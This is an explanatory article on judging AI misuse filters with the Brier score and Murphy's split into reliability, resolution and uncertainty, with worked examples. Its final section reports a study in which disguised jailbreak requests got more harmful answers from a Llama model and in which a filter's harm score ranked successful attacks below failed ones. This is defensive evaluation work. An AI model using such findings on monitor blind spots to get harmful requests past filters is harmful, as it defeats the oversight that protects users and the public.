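# Using Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score to judge AI misuse filters

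## Misuse filters, harm scores and the Brier score

A misuse filter is a classifier that AI companies use to catch messages to or from a language model that would help someone do harm. It gives each message a harm score between 0 and 1, and the operator blocks the message, escalates it or lets it through based on that score. People often read the score as a probability, so that 0.9 would mean a 90% chance that the message is harmful. One can check this reading with a method from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a way to score forecasts such as "70% chance of rain". In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split Brier's score into three terms called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. The split separates errors in the stated probabilities from a failure to tell rainy days from dry ones, and the arithmetic is the same when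 the event is a harmful message.

### From a score to an action

A threshold turns the score into a decision. The simplest filters block everything that scores at or above one number, say 0.5, and pass the rest. Some systems can also send a prompt to review. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a filter for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when its unsafe score reaches 0.43. Below that, it sends the prompt to review if no class has a probability above 0.55, and otherwise allows it. Its developers chose these settings on a development set, weighing missed harm against false alarms, and kept a stricter threshold of 0.35 for operators who want to catch more harmful prompts.

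*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production filter at the AI company Anthropic that works in two stages. A classifier that needs very little computation scores all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier that needs more. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the first classifier escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. A false alarm at the first stage therefore adds a little computing time, but the second classifier never checks a harmful exchange that scores below the first threshold.

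A threshold can work even if the score is not meaningful as a probability. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the developers of the earlier version of this filter tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks while false alarms stayed under fixed caps. One cap was 5% of the single-turn queries in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and they call this calibration. Statisticians use the word for the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which a filter's scores can lack even when it hits its refusal rate exactly.

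### Harm, refusal and the difference between them

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early guard model, a misuse filter made from a language model. The model receives written safety guidelines and a conversation, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". It can classify either the user's message or the assistant's answer, depending on the instruction. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the answer is harmful, so a single conversation can hold two events with different outcomes, and a harm score is hard to interpret without knowing which event it refers to. Anthropic's newer filter scores the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless on their own.

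A refusal classifier detects whether a model declined to answer, which a harm score may not reveal. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. A model may explain the command, or it may wrongly decline to assist with violence. Both replies are harmless, so a harm score cannot show which one the user got. The team also tested inferring refusal from harm, by counting every harmful answer as compliance and every safe one as a refusal. On their test answers, Llama Guard 2 reached an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, where 100 is best) of 90.8 for harm but only 64.1 for refusal inferred this way. OpenAI also warns developers in its moderation guide that a refusal can itself trigger a harm flag if it discusses harmful content.

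Separately from the filter, a model can be trained to refuse requests in its text replies. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. These refusals can be counted, but each is a yes or a no, with no graded score to compare with an observed frequency. If a test records only whether a harmful answer came back, it combines the filter's blocks and the model's refusals into one figure, which can't be used to judge the filter's harm scores.

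### Where the harm score comes from

A language model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token (word or word fragment) that could come next, and likelier tokens have higher logits. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to get a harm score from a guard model, which is to take the logits z of the two label tokens, ignore all the others, and rescale so that the two results sum to one.

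harm score = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

With a logit of 3 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe", the harm score is 0.12. The rescaling discards how much probability the model put on other tokens. If a model puts 3% of its probability on "unsafe", 1% on "safe" and 96% on other tokens, the harm score is still 0.75, which looks confident.

The alternative is a classifier head, a small component that developers train on the internal activations of a larger model. It computes a single number from those activations, which a sigmoid function converts to a value between 0 and 1. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) uses such a head for a guard model that handles both images and text. Anthropic's first-stage classifier is simpler, a linear function of the activations of the model it protects. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the logits of the two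 stages with weights of 0.55 and 0.45.

Either recipe guarantees a number between 0 and 1. Neither guarantees that 12% of the messages with a score of 0.12 are harmful.

A harm score depends on the filter's settings. Google's guard model *ShieldGemma* (2024) computes its probability from the likelihoods of "Yes" and "No" with two adjustable constants, a temperature T and a smoothing term α. If "Yes" has likelihood 0.8 and "No" 0.2 for a message, the score is 0.80 with T = 1 and α = 0, the values Google used in its tests. Raising T to 2 lowers the score to 0.67, and keeping T at 1 but setting α to 0.5 lowers it to 0.65, although the message is just as harmful.

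The harm score also depends on things unrelated to harm. Liu and colleagues gave several guard models a message consisting of a single space. Aegis-Guard-Defensive returned a harm score of about 0.71, while Llama Guard 2 returned 0.01. When the message was just the word "unsafe", the original Llama Guard's score rose from about 0.25 to 0.82. The team also used Llama Guard to classify blank answers, which contain nothing harmful. The average harm score was 0.38 after harmless prompts and 0.71 after harmful ones, so the prompt affected the score given to the answer.

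Developers sometimes deliberately train a classifier to give scores that aren't probabilities. Anthropic's first-stage classifier scores an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels describe the exchange as a whole. Suppose half of all exchanges with a certain harmless opening turn harmful later on. During the opening, the correct probability that the exchange will turn harmful is 0.5. A high score at any point cuts off the answer, so Cunningham and colleagues did not want the classifier to give the opening a score of 0.5. They chose a training loss that puts almost no weight on low-scoring positions, which lets the classifier score the opening as harmless.

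When a guard model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, it has usually settled on the verdict by the time it reaches the verdict token. Na found that 99.8% of one such model's scores were at zero or one, which leaves hardly any room to move a threshold. When Na allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless messages, the model kept about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful messages it catches).

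OpenAI's changing descriptions of its moderation scores show that a score between 0 and 1 may or may not be a probability. The company's older documentation, reproduced in a forum post titled *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, described scores in this range that "should not be interpreted as probabilities". Later, OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model* introduced scores designed to represent the probability of a policy violation, partly so that developers could keep their thresholds when the model changed. The current guide describes the scores as the model's confidence and notes that policies built on them may need recalibration over time. Since all three descriptions fit the same range of numbers, only comparing a filter's scores with outcomes can show which description is right for that filter.

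### The Brier score

The Brier score makes that comparison. Write p for a message's harm score and y for the outcome, 1 if the message is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)² over all N messages:

BS = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The Brier score runs from 0, for perfect predictions, to 1, for predictions that are always certain and wrong, so lower is better. A harmful message with a harm score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, and a harmless message with the same score adds 0.81. Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the values in his 1950 paper are twice those of the modern formula. In the paper's example of ten forecasts and three rainy days, the forecasts score 0.095 on the modern scale, compared with 0.21 for forecasting "30%" every day. Guard-model developers also use the measure. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026),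 for instance, lists Brier scores for several guard models.

The squaring is there for a reason. Brier worried about forecasters who play the system, i.e. who state whatever number earns the best mark instead of the one they believe. A score is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let q be the true probability that a message is harmful and p the reported one:

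expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the reported probability p, and it is smallest when p equals q. The other term, q(1 − q), comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no choice of p can lower it.

Some other penalties that look just as reasonable fail this test. One is the plain distance between p and y, without squaring. For a message with a 5% chance of being harmful, reporting 0.05 has an expected penalty of 0.095, while reporting 0 has an expected penalty of only 0.05, so the plain distance rewards rounding the risk down to zero. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.05 is slightly better, with an expected penalty of 0.0475 against 0.05 for reporting 0. Most traffic to a misuse filter is low-risk, so a penalty that rewards reporting 0 would distort most of the filter's scores.

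### Calibration, ranking and base rate

A filter's scores are calibrated if a share p of the messages with score p are harmful. If a filter gives 100 messages a score of 0.20 and 20 of them are harmful, it is calibrated at that level. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts the same way. When the stated chance was 80% or more, it rained only half the time, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts can be no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella, for example if the forecaster states the long-run average chance of rain every day.

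Ranking concerns only the order of the scores. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one. If two harmful messages score 0.3 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.1 and 0.4, the harmful message scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four scores could change their calibration but would leave the AUROC at 0.75, because their order would stay the same.

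The base rate is the share of all messages that are harmful. Developers usually train filters on data with a much higher base rate than real traffic. Of the 13,997 prompts that Inan and colleagues collected for training and testing Llama Guard, 6,769 (48%) were unsafe. If a filter is perfectly calibrated on that mixture and then used on traffic with a base rate of 2%, only about 16% of the messages it scores at 0.9 will be harmful, even if harmful and harmless messages each look exactly as they did before. The filter still ranks messages as well as it did, but its scores now greatly overstate the probability of harm.

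### An example filter

The following example uses an invented filter, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The filter has only three score levels and has processed 10,000 messages, each known to be harmful or harmless.

| Harm score | Messages | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 18 | 8,982 | 0.2% |
| 0.20 | 800 | 40 | 760 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 142 | 58 | 71% |
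| All | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |

The base rate is 2%. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks the 200 messages in the top group, including 142 of the 200 harmful messages (71%) and 58 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 would catch 182 harmful messages but also block 818 harmless ones.

The filter's squared errors add up to 18.5 in the bottom group, 56.0 in the middle and 48.4 at the top, which gives a Brier score of 0.0123 on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. A filter that gave every message a score of 0.02, and so did not separate harmful messages from harmless ones, would get 0.0196. When the base rate is low, even a useless filter has a small Brier score, and we can learn little from the score alone about what is wrong with a better filter.

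The middle group has two faults. Its messages have a score of 0.20, but only 5% of them are harmful. Changing the score to 0.05 would fix that, but the group would still contain 40 harmful messages and 760 harmless ones, and changing the score they share cannot separate them. When such a filter fails, the score may be wrong, or the filter may be unable to tell harmful messages from harmless ones.

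## Splitting the score into reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Murphy's decomposition measures these two faults separately. Reliability measures how far the harm scores are from the observed harm rates, and resolution measures how well the filter sorts messages into groups with different harm rates. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate.

### From two terms to three

Brier noted in 1950 that a low score requires stated probabilities that rise and fall with the observed frequencies, and many forecasts close to 0% or 100%, but the paper had no formula to separate the two. According to Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, Sanders was apparently the first to publish one, in 1963. Sanders divided the score into reliability and "resolution", a measure of how mixed the outcomes are among occasions with the same forecast. Forecasters wanted resolution in this sense to be low.

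How mixed the outcomes are depends partly on the forecaster's skill and partly on the event. If it hardly ever rains, even a forecaster with no skill will have groups of days that are nearly all dry. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, separated the two influences by using one term for the uncertainty of the event and a new measure of resolution, for which higher is better. Yates wrote in 1982 that this seemed to be the most widely used version, at least in psychology.

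The names still cause confusion. A filter with a reliability of zero is perfectly calibrated, and Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010) remark in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory* that "unreliability" would be a more accurate word. Some newer work uses different terms. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) calls reliability "miscalibration" and resolution "discrimination".

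### Deriving the split

Murphy's derivation was long and relied on quadratic equations and geometry. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Vieira, 2026) gives one that takes only a few lines.

Put all messages with the same harm score into one group. Group k has the score p_k and contains n_k of the N messages. Its harm rate h_k is the share of its messages that are harmful. Write b for the base rate. For one message in group k, add and subtract h_k inside the squared error and multiply out:

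(p_k − y)² = (p_k − h_k)² + 2(p_k − h_k)(h_k − y) + (h_k − y)²

Now take the average over the group. The product in the middle disappears, because h_k is the average of y in the group and the differences h_k − y therefore add up to zero. The last square is (1 − h_k)² for each harmful message and h_k² for each harmless one, and its average comes to h_k(1 − h_k), the variance of the outcomes within the group. Weighting each group by its size gives Sanders's version:

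BS = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − h_k)² + Σ (n_k/N) h_k(1 − h_k)

The middle group of the example filter has 800 messages, a score of 0.20 and a harm rate of 0.05, and its total squared error is 56.0. The gap between the score and the harm rate contributes 800 × 0.15² = 18.0 of that error. The mixture of harmful and harmless messages contributes the other 800 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 38.0. Correcting the score to 0.05 would remove only the 18.0.

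To get from Sanders to Murphy, start with the variance of the outcomes over all messages, which is b(1 − b). Writing y − b as (y − h_k) + (h_k − b) and squaring as before divides this variance into a part within the groups and a part between them:

b(1 − b) = Σ (n_k/N) h_k(1 − h_k) + Σ (n_k/N)(h_k − b)²

Solve this for the part within the groups and put the result into Sanders's equation:

BS = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − h_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(h_k − b)² + b(1 − b)

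= reliability − resolution + uncertainty

A common name for the part within the groups, which equals uncertainty minus resolution, is refinement.

The equation is exact if each group holds only messages with exactly the same score. A guard model that computes its score from logits can easily give every message a different score. Each group then has one member and a harm rate of 0 or 1, so resolution equals uncertainty and reliability equals the whole Brier score. In that case, we learn nothing from the split beyond the Brier score itself.

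The usual remedy is to group similar scores into bins and use each bin's average. The terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, and the choice of bins can bias them. The gap can be tiny. Siegert (2016), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sorted 27 temperature forecasts into five bins and found a gap of only 0.00007 for a Brier score of 0.139.

### Which scores supply each term

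The example filter has three score levels, so the split is exact. The table lists what each level adds to each term. Some column sums are off by one in the last digit because of rounding.

| Harm score | Share of messages | Harm rate | Added to reliability | Added to resolution | Added to refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.2% | 0.00006 | 0.00029 | 0.00180 |
| 0.20 | 8% | 5% | 0.00180 | 0.00007 | 0.00380 |
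| 0.90 | 2% | 71% | 0.00072 | 0.00952 | 0.00412 |
| All | 100% | 2% | 0.00258 | 0.00989 | 0.00971 |

Uncertainty is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.01960, and 0.00258 − 0.00989 + 0.01960 gives the Brier score of 0.01229.

The middle level holds 8% of the messages but accounts for 70% of the miscalibration. It contributes less than 1% of the resolution, since its harm rate of 5% isn't far from the base rate of 2%. The 200 messages at the top, where the harm rate is 71%, contribute 96% of the resolution.

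At the bottom level, the score of 0.01 is five times the true harm rate of 0.002, but this adds almost nothing to the reliability term because the gap of 0.008 is only 0.000064 when squared. Whether the gap matters in practice depends on what the operator does with low scores.

Resolution depends on how the filter groups the messages, not on the scores it gives them. Yates illustrates this with an absurd stock analyst who forecasts one of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on before each day the Dow Jones rises, and one of 10%, 30%, 50% and so on before every other day. The analyst's resolution is perfect. If a programming error swapped the example filter's scores of 0.01 and 0.90, resolution would stay at 0.00989, while the AUROC would fall from 0.94 to 0.06. The error would show up in reliability, which would rise from 0.00258 to 0.737. High resolution therefore means that the scores contain information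 about harm, but they may need relabelling before an operator can use them.

### What recalibration would save

Siegert gives the terms a practical meaning by comparing three sets of forecasts: the original forecasts, recalibrated forecasts set to the observed frequency in each group, and a constant forecast of the base rate. For the example filter, the recalibrated scores are 0.002, 0.05 and 0.71. Their Brier score is 0.00971, compared with 0.01229 for the original scores and 0.01960 for a constant forecast of 0.02.

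Reliability is the original Brier score minus the recalibrated one, 0.01229 − 0.00971 = 0.00258. This is how much squared error the operator could remove by recalibrating the filter. Resolution is the Brier score of the constant forecast minus the recalibrated one, 0.01960 − 0.00971 = 0.00989. This is how much the recalibrated filter improves on assigning the base rate to every message.

Poor reliability and poor resolution therefore need different repairs. As the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain, statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution. An operator with a table of past scores and outcomes can lower the example filter's Brier score to 0.00971 without changing the model, at least on the messages in the table. Lowering it further requires a filter that can distinguish some of the harmful messages in a group from the harmless ones, which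 usually means new training data, a larger model or more context.

People can also improve on one term without improving much on the other. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. One group practised with an accurate AI model that stated overly cautious probabilities. When the group later worked alone, its average reliability fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Its resolution rose by 0.010, but this gain was not credibly larger than in groups that had seen other versions of the model's output. The group had mainly learned to make less extreme judgements.

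Siegert also questions whether forecasts should be compared with the base rate. The comparison should be with whatever forecast one would use if the real one were missing. European summer temperatures were rising, so their long-term average was a poor substitute, and Siegert tried a forecast based on the previous year's temperature instead. On a related score for temperatures, this change lowered the uncertainty term from 0.215 to 0.179 and the resolution term from 0.079 to 0.043, and left reliability unchanged. The lower resolution term means that less of the same forecasts' success counted as skill.

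A company that already runs a keyword list or an older guard model would fall back on that filter if it didn't adopt another. A new filter may have high resolution by Murphy's definition and still add little to what the company has.

### The skill score and comparisons between filters

The Brier skill score expresses the result as a share of the uncertainty:

skill score = 1 − BS / uncertainty = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

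The skill score is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that does no better than a constant forecast of the base rate. The example filter scores 0.37, so its squared error is 37% lower than the constant forecast's. With perfect recalibration it would score 0.50. A filter that separates harmful messages from harmless ones can still have a negative skill score if its reliability term is larger than its resolution.

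Dividing by uncertainty matters most when the base rates differ. Yates imagines two diagnosticians, A with a Brier score of 0.13 and B with 0.23. Only 10% of A's patients have the disease, compared with 45% of B's, so always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.09 for A's patients and about 0.25 for B's. A therefore did worse than that forecast and B did slightly better, even though A had the better Brier score.

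Tests of misuse filters can mislead in the same way. On a test set like the one for Llama Guard, where about 48% of prompts were unsafe, uncertainty is close to 0.25, so a filter with a Brier score of 0.10 has a skill score of 0.60. On traffic with a base rate of 2%, the same Brier score would be about five times the score of a constant forecast of 2%. Even skill scores are hard to compare across such different data, because resolution and reliability also depend on the mix of messages.

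If two filters score the same messages, their uncertainty is identical and cancels out when their Brier scores are compared. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark, uses this to compare AI forecasting agents with the prices on a prediction market. An agent's advantage over the market is its gain in resolution plus the reduction in its reliability term. One agent it shows guesses at random and has a very large reliability term and almost no resolution. The agents built on language models have low reliability terms, and their resolution is close to the market's or higher. Two misuse filters with equal Brier scores can differ just as much in reliability and resolution, and an operator who can recalibrate should normally choose the one with more resolution.

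### The split for other proper scores

DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1982 that every proper score for yes-or-no events splits this way, not just the Brier score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the result to events with any finite number of outcomes.

The general version uses the divergence, which is the extra penalty a forecaster should expect for stating p when the true probability is q. For the Brier score, this is (p − q)², the term from the proof that the score is proper. Reliability is the average divergence between the stated scores and the harm rates, and resolution is the average divergence between the base rate and the harm rates. Uncertainty is the expected penalty for always stating the base rate.

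The best-known alternative is the log score. Its penalty is −ln p for a harmful message and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, where ln is the natural logarithm, and its divergence is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For the example filter, the log score is 0.0556, which splits into a reliability of 0.0147, a resolution of 0.0571 and an uncertainty of 0.0980. These figures are on a different scale from the Brier terms, but we can still compare each level's share. The 9,000 messages with a score of 0.01 account for 2% of the reliability term under the Brier score and 30% under the log score, because the log score's divergence depends on the ratio between 0.01 and 0.002 as well as on the small gap between them.

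Weijs and colleagues describe the Brier terms as approximations of the log terms, but the approximation fails at the extremes. If a filter gives a harmful message a score of exactly 0, the Brier score adds 1 to the sum of squared errors. The log score adds an infinite penalty, which no number of accurate forecasts can average out. In the split, the infinity appears in the reliability term. Weijs and colleagues consider this appropriate, since a forecaster should not rule out something that can happen. But the log score is awkward to use for a filter with millions of messages, some of them mislabelled, because a single message can make it infinite.

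### Blocks and refusals as forecasts of 0 or 1

A filter that only blocks or passes also makes a forecast, if we treat a block as a harm score of 1 and a pass as 0. We can treat a model's own refusals the same way, with 1 for refusing and 0 for answering. A wrong decision then has a squared error of 1 and a correct one has an error of 0, so the Brier score is the share of wrong decisions.

With a threshold of 0.5, the example filter makes 116 mistakes in 10,000 messages, half of them false blocks and half misses. Rounding its probabilities to 0 or 1 at that threshold gives a Brier score of 0.0116, better than the 0.0123 for the probabilities themselves. This seems odd at first, because Brier warned that forecasters who give only zeros and ones fool nobody but themselves if their skill does not justify it.

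| Version of the filter | Scores for the three groups | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.01, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.00258 | 0.00989 | 0.01229 |
| Block or pass | 0, 0, 1 | 0.00172 | 0.00972 | 0.01160 |
| Block or pass, recalibrated | 0.006, 0.006, 0.71 | 0 | 0.00972 | 0.00988 |
| Recalibrated scores | 0.002, 0.05, 0.71 | 0 | 0.00989 | 0.00971 |

The threshold improves the result only because the original probabilities are poor. In the middle group, 5% of the messages are harmful, and a forecast of 0 is closer to that than the original 0.20. In the top group, the threshold makes the forecast worse by moving it from 0.90 to 1 when the harm rate is 0.71. The improvement in the middle group happens to be larger.

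Resolution, however, falls slightly because the threshold merges the bottom and middle groups, even though messages in the middle group are 25 times as likely to be harmful. Bröcker proved that a forecast computed from another forecast never has more resolution than the original. A threshold can therefore improve a filter's Brier score by replacing poorly calibrated probabilities, but it cannot add information. After recalibration, the three-level version again has the better Brier score, at 0.0097 against 0.0099 for the two-level version.

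Weijs and colleagues argue that hardly anyone takes a yes-or-no forecast literally. Users recalibrate it by mentally assigning some probability to the outcome that the forecaster ruled out. Similarly, a reviewer who has learned that roughly seven in ten blocked messages are harmful is treating a block as a score of about 0.7. If a pass were taken literally, as a zero probability of harm, the 58 harmful messages that passed would give the filter an infinite log score.

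In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) calculate upper limits on the share of wrong decisions (the 0–1 risk) that guard models make on new data from the same source as their training data. They calculate separate limits on the Brier score and present these as a guarantee of calibration. In Sanders's version of the split, refinement is never negative, so the reliability term cannot be larger than the Brier score, and any upper limit on the Brier score also applies to reliability. When the base rate is 2%, however, the limit has to be very low to be informative. A limit of 0.05 would be more than twice the Brier score of always forecasting 2%.

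### Differences within a group and unequal costs

The split uses only the number of messages and the harm rate at each score, so it doesn't reflect differences among messages with the same score. Suppose that 200 of the 800 messages in the middle group are in Bangla, of which 30 are harmful, and the other 600 are in English, of which 10 are harmful. After recalibration the whole group has a score of 0.05, which matches its overall harm rate, so the reliability term is zero. But that score is a third of the true harm rate for the Bangla messages (15%) and three times the true rate for the English ones (1.7%). A filter that gave the two languages separate, correct scores would lower the Brier score from 0.00971 to 0.00945. The three terms don't show that this improvement is available unless one calculates them separately for each language.

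The Brier score also doesn't reflect how bad the operator considers each kind of mistake. If the example filter blocks messages with a predicted probability of 0.20 or higher, it makes 836 mistakes, of which 818 are false blocks and 18 are misses. As a yes-or-no forecast, it then has a Brier score of 0.0836, which is worse than the 0.02 for blocking nothing. But this threshold catches 40 more harmful messages than a threshold of 0.5, and an operator who considers a miss a hundred times as bad as a false block should prefer it by a wide margin.

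Using resolution alone does not solve this. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* points out that two sets of judgments with the same resolution can support opposite decisions at different thresholds. For example, out of the same 10,000 messages, a narrow filter might flag 100, of which 60 are harmful, and a broad filter might flag 1,000, of which 195 are harmful. Both filters would have a resolution of 0.0034.

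If a miss is as bad as a false block, the narrow filter is better. Blocking what it flags leads to 180 mistakes, whereas the best use of the broad filter is to block nothing, which leads to 200 misses. The broad filter is better if a miss is nine times as bad as a false block. When each false block counts as 1 and each miss as 9, its mistakes add up to 850, compared with 1,300 for the narrow filter.

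The Brier score makes an implicit assumption about how bad each kind of error is, and that assumption is odd for a misuse filter. According to Weijs and colleagues, one can read the score as the value of a forecast to many users whose losses from errors are spread evenly over the whole range. For a misuse filter, let a false block carry a loss of c and a miss a loss of 1 − c, and let each operator block every message with a score above c. A harmful message with score p gets past all operators whose c is higher than p, and averaging their losses over all values of c from 0 to 1 gives (1 − p)²/2. For a harmless message the average is p²/2. Both are half the squared error. But half of these imaginary operators have c above 0.5, which means they would rather let a harmful message through than block a harmless one.

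## Defining the event and labelling the traffic

The example filter's messages were already labelled harmful or harmless. A real operator has to decide what "harmful" means and then label the messages. The event being predicted could be that the message breaks a written policy, that the sender intends harm, that the target model (the model behind the filter) complies, or that real-world harm follows. A score of 0.20 may be about right for one of these events and far off for another.

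### Four candidate events

A written policy is the most practical choice, because labellers can apply it using only the text of a conversation. But the event is only as well defined as the policy's wording. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, under several definitions of non-violent crime. The labels differed for 20.9% to 58.7% of conversations, depending on which two definitions were compared.

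Policies also change. Berlin and Swanda's first detailed definition of harassment excluded political criticism of public figures, and it missed 17 requests to invent defamatory material about named politicians. They later revised it. After a revision like that, an operator has to relabel the old sample to compare this month's Brier score with last month's.

The sender's intent is harder to label, since two people can send the same words for different reasons. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators had to infer intent from the prompt alone, so in practice the event is that the text suggests a harmful aim. They also graded harm on a four-point scale with two "uncertain" grades in the middle. Anyone who converts such grades to zeros and ones has to choose a cut-off, and that choice changes the base rate.

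Berlin and Swanda label intent and content separately. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the model refuses, the intent is harmful but the content is not. If a user asks for a summary of a forum thread whose posters turn out to be coordinating abuse, the content is harmful but the intent is not.

Many operators care more about whether the target model complies, since a refused request gives the sender little. This event depends on the model as well as the message. The data also lack outcomes for messages that the filter blocks, because the model never answers them. The operator has to run the model on those messages separately to find out what it would have written.

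Operators ultimately want to prevent actual harm, but it happens outside the system, perhaps months later, and they rarely learn of it. When a block succeeds, they also can't observe whether harm would have followed. Nobody can check calibration for this event on ordinary traffic, so operators have to use one of the other events instead.

### Calibrated for one event but not another

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and had another language model judge the answers. The source datasets label 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 3.66% of the answers were judged harmful.

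A calibrated filter's average score equals the base rate, because the score matches the harm rate at every level. On this collection, the average would be 0.53 for a filter calibrated for malicious prompts and 0.037 for one calibrated for harmful answers, so the same set of scores cannot be calibrated for both.

Perfect knowledge of one event may be of little use for forecasting the other. The prompt label and the answer label agree for only 50.46% of the pairs. A filter that reproduced the prompt labels as zeros and ones would have a Brier score of 0 for malicious prompts and 0.495 for harmful answers. A filter that always forecast 3.66% would do better on harmful answers, with a score of 0.035.

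The labels also depend on the target model. Gemma 3 27B gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the prompts and Qwen 2.5 14B to 1.5%, so scores calibrated for the first model would be about four times too high for the second. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven.

The same thing can happen to the example filter. Suppose its outcomes record policy violations, the operator has recalibrated its scores to 0.002, 0.05 and 0.71, and the target model refuses half of the violating requests at every score level. If the event is instead defined as the model complying with a violating request, the harm rate at each level is half the score. Reliability rises from 0 to 0.0026, resolution falls from 0.0099 to 0.0025, and the skill score drops from 0.50 to just below zero. Halving the scores would repair the calibration, because the levels are still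 in the right order.

For a refusal classifier, the event is a refusal. The outcome is 1 whenever the model refuses, even if the request was harmless, and the base rate is the share of all answers that are refusals. Labellers need a rule for mixed cases, such as when the model refuses one part of a request and helps with the rest.

### A score that ranks successful attacks backwards

Refusals may be spread unevenly across the score levels. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, each in a plain and a disguised version. The harmless requests got the same disguises, so a score could not do well just by detecting a disguise.

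Before Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote each answer, the team computed a harm score from its attention patterns, which show how strongly the model draws on different parts of its input. They had trained the score to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. They then let the model answer every request without the measuring device and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

The disguises raised the number of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 5 to 27 out of 100. They also made harmful requests harder to tell from harmless ones, lowering the AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803. Among the 100 disguised harmful requests, the 27 that succeeded tended to score lower than the 73 that failed, with an AUROC of 0.220 for separating the two groups. This reversal was already present among the plain harmful requests, where the AUROC was 0.128, although only five of those requests succeeded.

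Luo and colleagues also turned the score into a filter, with a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts. It blocked 5.7% of other harmless prompts in a test. Among the disguised harmful requests, it blocked 42.5% of the attempts that would have failed without it but only 14.8% of those that would have succeeded.

| Disguised harmful requests | Total | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
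| Blocked | 35 | 4 | 31 | 11% |
| Passed | 65 | 23 | 42 | 35% |
| All | 100 | 27 | 73 | 27% |

If we treat a block as a forecast of success and a pass as a forecast of failure, 54 of the 100 forecasts are wrong. The Brier score of 0.54 splits into a reliability of 0.356, a resolution of 0.013 and an uncertainty of 0.197. As with Yates's stock analyst, resolution is positive even though the filter ranks the traffic in the wrong order. The reversal appears in the reliability term.

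The filter still stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have while blocking the same share of harmless prompts. With a looser threshold, meant to block 10% of harmless prompts, it stopped 80.8% of the failed attacks and 29.6% of the successful ones.

A score for harmful intent does not always rank success backwards, but a good AUROC for intent is no evidence that it ranks success correctly. When the team computed the attention score from each target model itself, the AUROC for success was 0.078 for Qwen and 0.470 for Mistral. The Mistral result is close to chance, as is the 0.507 for Llama Guard, used as a filter on the same disguised prompts. On 350 less controlled adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, the AUROC was 0.359 for the attention score and 0.625 for Llama Guard.

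The main result is based on only 27 successes and on automated labels. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, counted 14 of the 27 as successes, but the AUROC was again 0.220. A classifier trained on outcomes, using the same internal features, reached an AUROC of 0.930 on requests it had not seen, so the information needed to predict success was available before the model answered.

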